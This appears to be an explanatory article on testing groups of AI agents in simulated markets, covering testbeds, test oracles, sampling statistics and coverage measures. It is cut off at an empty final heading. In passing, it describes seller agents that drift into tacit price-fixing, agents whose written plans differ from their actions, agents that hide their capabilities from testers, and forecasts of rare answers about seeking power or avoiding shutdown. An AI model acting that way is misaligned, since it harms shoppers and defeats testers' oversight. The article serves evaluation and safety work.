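# Testing collectives of AI agents in simulation, and how much such tests can cover

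## What it means to test a collective of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory. It plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, judging each by its scores on set tasks. A collective is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them as a team. To test a collective, researchers run the whole group in a simulated environment, usually several times, and observe what its members do together.

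Researchers test agents together because a group can do things that none of its members does alone. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

Imagine a simulated market with ten agents. Six shop for people who all want the same pair of headphones, and four sell the headphones for different shops. Each seller agent has one instruction, to earn its shop a good margin. Suppose that after a few days of trading, each seller finds that its rivals match every price cut within the hour and often copy price rises, so it stops cutting. Prices settle well above the competitive level, and the six shoppers pay them. No seller wrote to another, lied or broke its instructions, and a tester who examined any one of them alone would find a sensible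 pricing assistant. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar hypothetical case. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, produced the report for the Australian government.

Looking inside a model would not obviously show a tester how a collective will behave. A model's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds to any input. Weight-level assurance is evidence for safety drawn from those numbers and from the model's internal activity, not from its outputs alone. Reid and colleagues called the methods for this "largely underdeveloped" in 2025. Even if the methods worked perfectly, the tester would know how one seller agent responds to whatever it sees, but what it sees depends on the other nine agents, on what their owners told them, and on how quickly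 the site publishes a new price. The weights contain none of that information.

Someone who knew every detail of the setup, including the models' weights, could in principle calculate the odds of a price climb without simulating anything. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) argues that this is infeasible in practice when feedback, competition and early accidents shape the outcome, because the mathematics quickly becomes intractable and simulation becomes necessary. The argument is older than language models, and it is probably too strong as a general rule, since a crude approximation sometimes predicts a crowd quite well. But it does explain why people who want to know how a group of agents will behave tend to start by running them together.

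### The steps of a test

A test begins with a configuration, which is everything the tester fixes before the start: the models, the number of agents, their roles, prompts, tools and links, and the environment. Many experiments depend on one part of the configuration, the mix, which is how many agents run on each model, such as seven on one company's model and three on another's.

Most of the tester's other choices are easy to overlook. In the headphone market, the tester has to decide whether sellers see one another's prices or only their own sales, whether shoppers can share tips, whether messages are free text or forms, and whether agents remember trading from one day to the next. The tester also decides which controls to include, such as a spending limit or a monitor that can halt trade. Reid and colleagues argue that changing a prompt's wording or giving an agent a new tool effectively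 makes it a different agent, so a test should use the agents exactly as their owners will deploy them. Taken literally, this means every result applies only to the exact versions of the agents tested. As a partial remedy, they suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning and checking whether the group's behaviour changes.

A run is one simulation of one configuration from start to finish. A testbed is the software that provides the simulated environment and records what the agents do. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source testbed in which customers' agents look for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and buy from them. During a run, the tester can vary how long the market stays open and how it responds. The environment may run on fixed rules, a statistical model, or another language model that makes up events. The tester can also interfere by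 cutting a channel between agents, breaking a tool, or adding an agent that malfunctions. A short run can miss behavior that takes time to develop. The sellers in the example needed days to learn that price cuts were unprofitable, so a test that stopped after the first sale would have missed this.

*BazaarBench* (2026) has the same parts at ten times the size. It simulates a marketplace where agents buy and sell for ordinary consumers. The researchers first let 100 agents, all on one model, trade for 30 simulated days in steps of two simulated hours, and saved the state of the market. They then switched every fifth agent to a model under test, left the other 80 unchanged, and let trading continue from the saved state, with every agent keeping its persona, stock and history. Combining three starting markets, five tested models and three sets of instructions gave 45 continuations.

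While the agents trade, the testbed keeps a log. For the headphone market, it would include every posted price, message and purchase, the stock left in each shop, and the text in which each agent reasons about its next move. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its action, and sometimes an agent writes down one plan and carries out another. A log in which no seller mentions keeping prices high is therefore weak evidence that none of them is doing so. A tester with access to the weights can also record the models' internal activity during the same run.

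After a run, a rule or judge has to decide whether it counts as a failure. Software testers call this the test oracle. *BazaarBench* defines six types of safety failure, which the researchers look for in the messages and actions and link to the transactions affected. The testbed also records each item's owner and condition, so the researchers can check a seller's description against that record.

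The headphone market is harder to judge, because an oracle that checks the agents one by one will pass all ten. A rule for the group might forbid the average price from staying more than 20 per cent above cost for a week, but the 20 per cent is arbitrary, and four honest shops with high rents might exceed it. Testers often give such judgements to another language model, which can read free text and weigh context. Reid and colleagues warn in the 2026 report that such a judge may make the same mistakes as the agents it grades, or be too agreeable towards them. Some researchers give no verdict. The framework in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* measures whether an agent attracts demand, keeps its users and survives competition over time. These are good measures of a seller's success, but the four sellers in the example would also score well on them.

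Finally, the tester repeats the run with different random draws. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. In one run, a seller may cut its price on the first morning and the others follow, while in the next no seller does and prices climb. Each run counts as one observation of the collective, even if the agents exchange thousands of messages, because those messages influence one another.

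By that standard, the 45 continuations in *BazaarBench* are a smaller sample than they appear, because each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once and all 45 branch from just three histories. Starting from a shared history is a sound way to isolate what the newcomers change, but a difference between any two continuations could still be due to chance. Rare failures are even harder to test for. Reid and colleagues doubt that repeating a run under normal conditions is a good way to find them, and would rather provoke them with faults and hostile agents.

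### Sandbox economies

Nobody loses money in a simulated market, which is both its purpose and its most obvious difference from a deployed one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, offer terms for describing this difference. They define a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside the sandbox can influence the human economy outside, and events outside can influence the sandbox. They also distinguish sandboxes that people build on purpose, for example to experiment safely, from those that may emerge without planning as more firms and households adopt agents.

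Inside a testbed, the ten-agent market is a deliberate and nearly impermeable sandbox. Connecting it to real bank cards makes it permeable in both directions. The price climb then costs six people money, and a product recall, a port strike or a social media rumour can change what the agents do.

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is drifting towards a large, unplanned agent economy that is highly permeable. At the extreme, agents would simply take part in the existing economy. The researchers worry about something like the flash crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that they attribute to trading algorithms reacting to one another faster than people could. If the agent economy is permeable, a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. Guardrails, and perhaps a separate currency for agents, can lower the permeability, but no single firm or government controls it, because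 it results from the choices of many parties.

They expect that higher-risk sectors may have to test agents in an impermeable sandbox first. But they also say that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless as an economy, so any useful agent market will be open to outside influences that are absent from a sealed test.

### Who governs the agents

A tester can write down more or less of the configuration in advance, depending on who controls the agents. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

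Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If a single company ran all ten agents in the headphone market, its testers could list each model, prompt and tool, assemble the real system in a closed environment and watch it. No other tier offers better conditions for testing, but tests can still miss things because agents and links may change once the system is in use, and agents adapt to each other. A company can also be wrong about which tier it is in. It may build a service for human customers and find that some of them send an agent instead, which adds an untested agent to the collective. Most firms are not yet near the harder tiers. The industry representatives whom the Gradient Institute consulted in mid-2026 described many separate agents inside organisations, but few systems of agents that anyone had deliberately connected.

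Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept a common set of rules, as shops do on an online marketplace. The headphone example fits this case most naturally. The owner of one seller agent knows that agent thoroughly, along with the marketplace's terms and message formats, but can't see the models, prompts or memories of the other nine agents. The marketplace can require everyone to bring their agents to a joint test, which would reveal the real mix. Without a joint test, the owner has to invent plausible counterparts, for instance by running more copies of its own agent. Reid and colleagues rate this as the less valid option. Ten copies of one agent simulate a single-model market, which may never occur.

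In open environments, nobody governs the whole collective. Any agent may join, and the tester may be unable to tell who owns it, what its goals are, or whether it is an agent at all. Testers can be certain only about their own agent. They have to guess the rest of the configuration, and those guesses soon go out of date. The 2026 report describes a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents and, six months later, competes with dozens for the same scarce slots. Unfamiliar agents may also hide their capabilities. A single demonstration proves that an agent has a capability, but proving that it lacks one would take an exhaustive search while the agent tries to avoid detection. Testers can still measure how well their own agent stands up to a capable and hostile counterpart, which is useful but much narrower than predicting what the collective will do.

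### Coverage, prediction and replacement

Coverage is the share of a stated set of possibilities that the tests have exercised, so it has no meaning until someone states the set. With enough time, a tester could try every mix of two models among ten agents, but not every shopper who might visit the market. The tiers differ largely in whether the tester could test the whole set.

A finding from a testbed may not hold in the deployed market, or may hold there for only a month. Whether it holds outside the testbed is called its external validity. Reid and colleagues do not think that testing before deployment is enough, and propose four stages: simulation, sandboxed tests under realistic constraints, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, invites proposals for testbeds that come with a principled account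 of when to trust their results. It also wants the testbeds to hold realistic numbers of agents and capture the behaviour of the most advanced models, but acknowledges that each aim makes the other harder to meet. One idea it would fund is using smaller models to stand in for the large ones.

It is still unclear whether collective tests could replace weight-level assurance or only add to it. A run shows what ten agents did in one market, but not why they did it or what a seller would do in a situation that no run produced. Evidence from the weights might someday answer those questions for one model at a time, but it would not show which other agents are in the market.

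## How many configurations exist and what passed tests can prove

### Counting the configurations

Suppose each of the ten agents in the headphone market can run on any of four models, and a tester cares only how many agents run on each. Each mix can be drawn as ten dots in a row, one per agent, with three bars dividing them into four groups, one per model. The dots and bars fill 13 positions, and choosing which three hold bars fixes the mix, so there are C(13, 3) = 286 mixes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In general, there are C(n+k−1, k−1) ways to divide n agents among k models.

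It probably matters which agent has which model, though. A model that bargains hard will affect the market differently as a seller than as a shopper. If the four sellers are interchangeable, and so are the six shoppers, there are 35 ways to assign the four models to the sellers and 84 ways to assign them to the shoppers, which makes 2,940 combinations. If all ten agents have different roles, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576. The tester may also want to try 20 environments and three communication networks (patterns of who can message whom).

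| What the tester treats as different | Configurations | Time for one run of each, at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The mix only | 286 | under 5 hours |
| The mix among sellers and the mix among shoppers | 2,940 | 2 days |
| The model in each of ten distinct roles | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| The same, with 20 environments and 3 networks | 62,914,560 | 120 years |
| The same, with 5 possible wordings of each agent's prompt | about 6 × 10^14 | over a billion years |

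A firm with 1,000 machines could finish the 120 years of testing in about six weeks, but testing the prompt wordings would take the same machines more than a million years. A proper test would take longer still, because it would repeat each configuration many times.

Even a single chatbot has a very large number of possible conversations. *Neo* (Wang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that eBay engineers built to test a chatbot for sellers by simulating a customer. Wang and colleagues put the number of possible test sessions with n questions at n! × (I × T)^n, where I is the number of intentions the simulated customer can have and T is the number of emotional tones. The factorial arises because each new question can follow up any earlier one or start a new topic. With four intentions, 21 tones and five questions, the formula gives about 500 billion sessions. Wang and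 colleagues call this an upper bound because practical constraints rule out many sessions.

### What 300 clean runs prove

A tester who can't run everything has to draw a sample. Suppose the tester draws 300 runs at random and none fails. Let p be the unknown probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs in a row all pass is (1−p)^n. The tester now looks for the largest p that would still let a clean record happen 5 per cent of the time:

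(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent.

A bound of 1 per cent still allows many failures. A collective that fails once in 1,000 runs has about a three in four chance of passing all 300. If the market then opens 10,000 times, the collective would fail about ten times on average. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need three million clean runs, which would take almost six years at one a minute.

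Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement and notes that it can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. Likewise, after 300 runs of an agent market without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent, even if the market never fails.

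*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using upper bounds on the failure rate, calculated from tests with no failures, in later predictions or decisions. Suppose a marketplace tests one spending limit in 300 runs and another in 3,000, and sees no failures with either. The bounds are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. A manager who concludes that the second limit is ten times safer is mistaken, because the bounds differ only in the number of runs behind them. The paper advises starting from a probability distribution that reflects everything already known, updating it with the test results, and using the whole updated distribution in the decision. This is sensible when people know something useful beforehand, but for a new kind of agent market, two experts could reasonably start from very different distributions.

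The derivation has no term for the number of configurations, so 300 passed tests on random draws give the same 1 per cent bound whether there are 286 configurations or 63 million. Random sampling therefore avoids much of the problem of having too many configurations to test. But the bound applies to the average failure rate over the distribution the tester drew from. If all 63 million configurations are equally likely, about 600,000 of them could fail every time without exceeding the bound. That is tolerable if deployed markets reach those configurations only by chance, but much less so if an attacker can search for them.

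The bound also applies to deployment only if each kind of run is as common in the tests as it is in deployment. Suppose a tester samples the 286 mixes with equal probability. The mix with all ten agents on the same cheap model then comes up about once in 300 runs. If that mix fails a fifth of the time, the tester has about an 80 per cent chance of seeing no failure from it in those runs. If most firms later buy the cheap model and half of all deployed markets have this mix, one market in ten will fail because of it, which is ten times the bound. A company that runs every agent itself can estimate from its records how often each mix occurs, but nobody has such records for an open environment.

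### Why a thousand agents are still one observation

If the failure in question is a price climb, a single run with 1,000 agents counts as one observation, because the run had only one opportunity to show it. With n = 1, the equation above becomes 1−p = 0.05, so after one clean run the upper bound on how often the market fails is 95 per cent. Counting each agent as a separate observation would wrongly lower that bound to 0.3 per cent.

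Some questions are about individual agents, such as what share of sellers lie about an item's condition. For these questions, a run with many agents provides more information than a single observation, but usually far less than the same number of independent agents would. If r is the correlation between any two agents in the same run, then m agents provide about as much information about the average as m / (1 + (m−1)r) independent ones. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten independent agents.

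Agents' behavior can be correlated because they see the same prices, they answer one another's messages, and many of them may run on the same model. Agents built on similar models tend to have the same weaknesses, so an input that makes one fail is likely to make the others fail, a danger Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. Simulating 1,000 agents can still be useful, because a market of 1,000 may behave quite differently from a market of ten. But the bound on the market's failure rate depends on how many times the tester runs the simulation.

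### Very rare failures

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Even then, one failure would be a very poor basis for estimating a rate.

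Fixing faults along the way doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent over the first six recorded stages of debugging. They extended the trend and found that the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but that the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. They also found that, in theory, even very low failure rates can be measured if a system receives inputs rarely and a tester can run each input much faster than real time. A simulated market can cover 30 days in less than 30 real days, but the speedup is limited because every simulated decision still needs a call to a language model.

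A headphone market doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. If its owner accepts one price climb in 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs without a climb will support the claim that the market meets that standard, and a computer could finish them in about two days. Butler and Finelli's figures are a serious obstacle only for collectives whose failures would be catastrophic.

Their argument about combining parts is also relevant to more ordinary collectives. Suppose a monitor agent watches a trading agent, each fails in one run in 1,000, and harm occurs only if both fail together. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in one run in a million. But the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a correction, which is zero only if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anything from zero to one in 1,000. Testing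 the two agents separately can't narrow this range, because the correction depends on how often they fail together.

Butler and Finelli made this point about having separate teams write programs to the same specification so that the correct versions can outvote a faulty one. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave 27 such versions a million inputs each and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Two agents on the same model have more in common than two programs by different teams, so one would expect them, if anything, to share more failures.

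Long tests without a shared failure can still mislead. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the true rate of shared failures is once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no shared failure, so a tester might conclude that the versions are independent, which would imply a shared failure around once in 10 billion hours. That rate would be too low by a factor of about 1,000. Butler and Finelli argue more generally that experiments can disprove an assumption about interactions but can't confirm it at failure rates too low to observe.

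### How little a clean record promises

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long stretch without failures says about the next stretch. They assumed that failures arrive at random at some constant but unknown rate, and that the observer begins with no idea what the rate is. After a failure-free period t0, the probability of surviving a further period t is then

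t0 / (t0 + t)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. A market that has run for 30 days without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 30, but less than an 8 per cent chance of lasting another year. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without failure before they could claim an even chance of another billion.

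Better knowledge at the start would improve these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it would have to supply nearly all of the observer's confidence. In their example, an observer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, and is willing to test it for 1,000. The test adds so little that the observer must practically believe the system can run that long before testing it. A good track record is a weak basis for such a belief. If a developer has built n systems and all of them met the requirement, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of meeting it. After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the eleventh system falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how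 similar two pieces of software are.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for, and that cheap simulation has moved it a long way. They reject the reading of many later writers, who cited the earlier paper as if it set a fixed limit. They add that once a tester can do a very large number of runs, other doubts become the main concern, especially whether the test software and the oracle are trustworthy.

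An oracle that misses every failure of one kind is a serious problem for testing agent collectives. If the oracle misses one failure in five at random, 300 runs without a reported failure support an upper bound of 1.25 per cent on the failure rate instead of 1 per cent, which is a small loss. But if it checks the agents one by one, and so misses every price climb, the tester could do a million more runs and learn nothing about price climbs.

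### Behaviours nobody has seen yet

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed. A tester can learn more by sorting the runs by what happened. Suppose the headphone market is run 100 times. Prices fall close to cost in 60 runs and climb in 25. One seller takes nearly all the trade in eight, and bargaining stalls in three. Each of the other four runs has an outcome that occurs only once, such as shoppers buying in bulk and reselling to one another.

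The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next run shows a new behaviour is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. Here four behaviours were seen exactly once in 100 runs, so the estimate is 4 per cent. Hsu (2025) mentions an intuitive way to understand the formula in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*. If each run is left out in turn, its behaviour is missing from the other 99 in exactly four cases, so a tester who had seen only those 99 would find the left-out run new four times in 100.

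Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as a problem in ecology, where a biologist who has caught some of the species in a forest wants to know how many remain. A kind of failure that no run has shown would count as a new behaviour, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of seeing something new. In the example, all the unseen kinds of failure together have an estimated probability of at most 4 per cent per run.

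The Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen behaviours is noisy, and it is a poor guide to how many there are. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* shows this with 100 random draws from 1,000 equally likely types, repeated five times. Each set of draws contained between 92 and 98 different types, so the true probability of drawing an unseen type next was always slightly over 90 per cent. The Good–Turing estimates were fairly close, ranging from 84 to 96 per cent. But the estimates of the total number of types based on the same figures were 664, 2,450, 1,200, 575 and 950.

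Good–Turing estimation assumes that the runs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A tester who steers later runs towards interesting results from earlier ones breaks this assumption. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts behaviours into categories. If every exact sequence of prices counts as its own behaviour, all 100 runs are unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. If the only two categories are "prices rose" and "prices fell", it drops to zero. Neither figure is useful, so the tester has to choose categories that separate the outcomes people care about, preferably before looking at the runs. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the missing 4 per cent could be harmless oddities or a crash.

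### From a small test to a large deployment

A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may still misbehave in a billion uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before any happen. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A query can be dangerous even if the model's first answer to it is harmless. A model given the same query 1,000 times might refuse 998 times and comply twice. Jones and colleagues call the share of bad answers the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for each query in a small test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.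 The researchers therefore fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it, which lets them use 1,000 queries to estimate the highest elicitation probability likely to occur among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimate fell within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of the time over a wider set of test sizes. Low estimates give developers false confidence. The method's estimate was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were also fairly accurate on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

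A factor of ten is a wide margin, but much better than no estimate. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, which would be hard to verify. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new purposes for a model.

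The experiments used single models. To apply the method to a collective, a tester would replace queries with configurations and measure how often each one fails. Jones and colleagues could often read a probability from the model's internal scores for the next word in a single step. A price climb develops over thousands of messages, so the tester would have to repeat whole runs to estimate its probability. Testing 1,000 configurations 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, or about ten weeks at one run a minute. Many configurations would show no failures in 100 runs, so the tester would have nothing to plot for them.

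Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when a model answers more queries of the same kind, which is comparable to opening 100,000 ten-agent headphone markets instead of 1,000. Growing a single market from ten agents to 1,000 is a different kind of scaling. It creates a new configuration, and a line fitted to small markets may not extend to it.

### When the raw count overstates the problem

Most of the 63 million configurations probably differ little from one another. If the four models fall into two pairs that behave alike, the million assignments of models to roles shrink to 1,024. If it also doesn't matter which model fills which role, only 11 mixes remain. With 20 environments and three networks, that makes 660 configurations. A tester could run each one 300 times in about four and a half months on one machine, or in a few hours on 1,000.

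Testers also need fewer configurations if failures depend on only a few settings at a time. If every failure comes from a particular pair of settings, such as one model in one environment, the tests need to include every pair at least once. Around a hundred well-chosen configurations, which software testers call a covering array, can do that. In a large population, each agent may respond mainly to the average behaviour of the rest, in which case mean-field theory could predict the population's behaviour from the proportion of each type of agent.

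Each of these shortcuts relies on an assumption about the collective. Merging roles works only if swapping two agents' models leaves the failure rate unchanged, which is unlikely if one agent is a seller and the other a shopper. Merging two models works only if they fail alike, and similar average behaviour is weak evidence of that. Two models might set nearly the same prices on an ordinary day but react very differently when a rival sends a threat. Testing every pair of settings can miss a failure that occurs only when three or more settings coincide.

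A tester can check these conditions, but doing so takes many runs. To have a four in five chance of telling a configuration that fails 1 per cent of the time from one that fails 3 per cent, the tester needs nearly 800 runs of each. For failures that occur once in a million runs, the check takes as many runs as the testing it was supposed to save. As with the interactions Butler and Finelli discuss, the tester can confirm that two configurations behave alike for common failures but has to assume it for rare ones.

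Designers can also build the system so that the conditions hold. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that reliability analysis is manageable only if few components interact and the ways they affect one another's failures are simple to model. They were writing about computers in life-critical uses such as air transport, but a marketplace could follow the same principle. It could restrict agents to fixed message formats, stop sellers from reacting to one another's prices more than once a day, and divide a large market into small groups that don't communicate. Each rule leaves fewer possibilities to test, but it may also make the agents less useful, and it needs an operator who can enforce it.

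## Ways to measure coverage

The denominator of a coverage score is the number of possibilities that the tests could have exercised, and whoever chooses it can change the score greatly without running more tests. A developer who has tested 15 of 20 environments can raise coverage from 75 to 100 per cent by declaring the other five out of scope. A denominator chosen honestly can still be a poor one, because coverage is only worth measuring if test suites that score higher also find more failures.

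### Pairs, triples and larger combinations

One kind of coverage counts combinations of settings. A set of tests has full t-way coverage if, for any t settings, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. A covering array is a table of such tests, with a row for each test and a column for each setting. In an example from a 2008 introduction by NIST, the US standards institute, a program with four on/off settings has 16 configurations, but five of them cover every combination of values for any two settings: the one with everything off, and the four with exactly one setting off.

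Suppose the ten agents in the headphone market all have different roles, and each can run on any of four models. Any two roles have 16 combinations of models, and each run tests only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 16 runs. With ten roles, 16 runs are too few. They could cover every pair only if no combination repeated, which means each model would fill each role in exactly four runs. Any given run would then have the same model in the first role as three other runs, the same model in the second role as another three, and so on. These groups could not overlap, because two runs that matched in two roles would repeat a combination. Ten roles would therefore need 30 other runs, but there are only 15, which is enough for five roles.

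*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives 21 runs as the minimum for seven roles, so ten roles need at least that many. The best array for ten roles in Colbourn's tables (2010) has 24 runs. In the same tables, the number of runs grows quickly as the tester covers larger combinations.

| Combinations covered | Runs known to be enough in 2010 | Time at one run a minute |
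|---|---|---|
| Every pair of roles | 24 | 24 minutes |
| Every three roles | 112 | under 2 hours |
| Every four roles | 508 | 8.5 hours |
| Every five roles | 2,044 | 34 hours |
| Every six roles | 11,197 | 8 days |
| All ten roles | 1,048,576 | 2 years |

A tester who can't run a full array can report partial coverage. *Improved Strength Four Covering Arrays with Three Symbols* (2015) defines this as the share of all t-way combinations that occur in the tests, and treats how best to use a fixed number of tests as a separate problem. The reported coverage depends heavily on t. The 24 runs, which take 24 minutes, cover 100 per cent of pairs, at most 37.5 per cent of triples, and about 0.002 per cent of complete configurations.

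According to NIST, studies of real software have found that six-way coverage is enough to reveal every error in most programs. If that were true of agent collectives, eight days of runs would replace two years. It probably is true of some faults, such as when one of two agents can't read the message format the other writes, but there are good reasons to doubt it for other failures.

One limitation is that agents behave partly at random. In ordinary software, a faulty combination of settings often fails every time, so a single test will expose it. But if a pair of models causes a price climb in one run in 20, a single run will miss it 95 per cent of the time. The tester needs 59 runs with that pair for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the climb. Repeating the whole 24-run array 59 times takes about a day, which is practical, but the array counts as full coverage even without the repeats.

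Failures that involve many agents are harder to cover. Suppose trading breaks down whenever seven or more of the ten agents run on the cheap model. If the tester treats the model in each role as a separate setting, this failure depends on at least seven settings at once. When each role is equally likely to get any of four models, only about one run in 285 has that many agents on the cheap model, so an array of 24 runs will probably miss the failure. The tester could instead treat the number of agents on the cheap model as a single setting with 11 values. The failure then depends on one setting, and 11 runs are enough to include every value. The number of settings a failure depends on is therefore partly a result of how the tester describes the configuration, and a tester who doesn't suspect that the number of agents on the cheap model matters won't include it as a setting.

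History is even harder to cover, because a covering array contains only what the tester fixes before the start. Sellers in the headphone market stop cutting prices after they have watched their rivals match several cuts, and no row of the array can specify that sequence of events. The tester can cover some histories by starting runs from saved markets, as *BazaarBench* did, but can't list them all. With five kinds of event and one event a day, there are nearly ten million possible histories after ten days.

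### Turn orders and tasks

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what the agents do during a run, whereas a covering array records only how the tester set them up. FLARE is a fuzzing tool for teams of agents that a developer has designed to work together, such as ShortsMaker, in which a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director produce a short video.

FLARE starts from the program's source code. One language model turns the prompts, settings and comments into a specification of how the agents depend on one another, when the work should end, what each agent should do and which tools it should call. Another language model builds the denominators for coverage. It lists the tasks that each agent can perform and adds three kinds of misbehaviour: producing nothing for three turns in a row, carrying on after the work is finished, and drifting off the task. It also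 lists every legal order of turns. ShortsMaker has one legal order if the developer fixes the turns, and two if the agents can speak freely, because the voice actor and the designer can then work in either order.

The tool then generates tasks for the team and runs them repeatedly with small changes. It may switch one agent to another model, or change its temperature, which controls how random its text is. If the agents speak freely, FLARE may also reshuffle their starting order. It doesn't alter the task, because the specification might not fit a different one. After each run, a language model matches the log against the listed behaviours and turn orders. FLARE becomes more likely to choose that task and kind of change again if the run covered something new, and less likely if it didn't. When time runs out, one language model searches the logs for departures from the specification and another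 checks its findings.

A fault in ShortsMaker shows why the specification is useful. After making the video, the director had to speak once more to end the job, but the settings didn't let any agent speak twice in a row, so the team got stuck in a loop. A tool that looks only for crashes would miss this fault because the program was still running.

Hui and colleagues tried FLARE on 16 small open-source applications, each with 80 to 550 lines of code. It covered 96.9 per cent of the legal turn orders, which they call inter-agent coverage, and 91.1 per cent of the listed behaviours, which they call intra-agent coverage. The best scores from three older fuzzing tools were 87.4 and 90.1 per cent. The difference in failures was much larger. The older tools found between two and six each, all of them crashes. FLARE found five crashes and 56 other failures, such as an agent that was supposed to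 analyse property listings in Rome and analysed Milan instead. (The paper's introduction counts 61 failures besides the crashes, but its results give 61 in total.)

Most of that gap probably comes from the test oracle. The older tools could detect only crashes, so they would have missed the other 56 failures even if all of them had occurred during their runs. FLARE found five crashes, and the best of the older tools found six. One older tool's runs covered nearly as many behaviours as FLARE's, so an oracle that read its logs would probably have found many failures there too, though some of the 56 may have occurred only in FLARE's runs. Running FLARE's oracle on the other tools' logs would show how much of the gap comes from the oracle.

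The coverage figures are less informative than they look. About two-thirds of the 9.5-point lead in inter-agent coverage comes from a single application, a chess simulation in which FLARE covered all the legal turn orders and the other tools covered none. Many of the applications are so simple that every tool scored 100 per cent. If the three kinds of misbehaviour are left out, both FLARE and one of the older tools covered every listed behaviour in all 16 applications. The missing 9 per cent or so therefore consists of loops, silences and digressions that never happened. A perfectly reliable team of agents could never score 100 per cent on this measure, and a tester can't tell from the score whether the tests failed to provoke misbehaviour or the team wasn't prone to it.

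The coverage scores also depend on the language model that writes the list of behaviours. Three of the researchers checked the specifications by hand and found 61 of the 64 parts correct, but this check did not cover the list. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro throughout FLARE, inter-agent coverage fell from 96.9 to 90.6 per cent and intra-agent coverage from 91.4 to 81.6 per cent, while the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. They attribute the rise to the newer model's better reasoning, which they say lets it detect subtler departures from the specification. Because each model wrote its own list and decided what counted as covered, the two sets of coverage scores aren't on the same scale.

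The method would be even harder to apply to an open market, where no rules set the order of turns. If ten agents can speak in any order, there are about 3.6 million orders in which each speaks exactly once, before counting any replies. FLARE keeps the list of paths finite by cutting off any that exceed a maximum number of turns, but in a market the score would depend largely on the maximum chosen.

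### The code around the model

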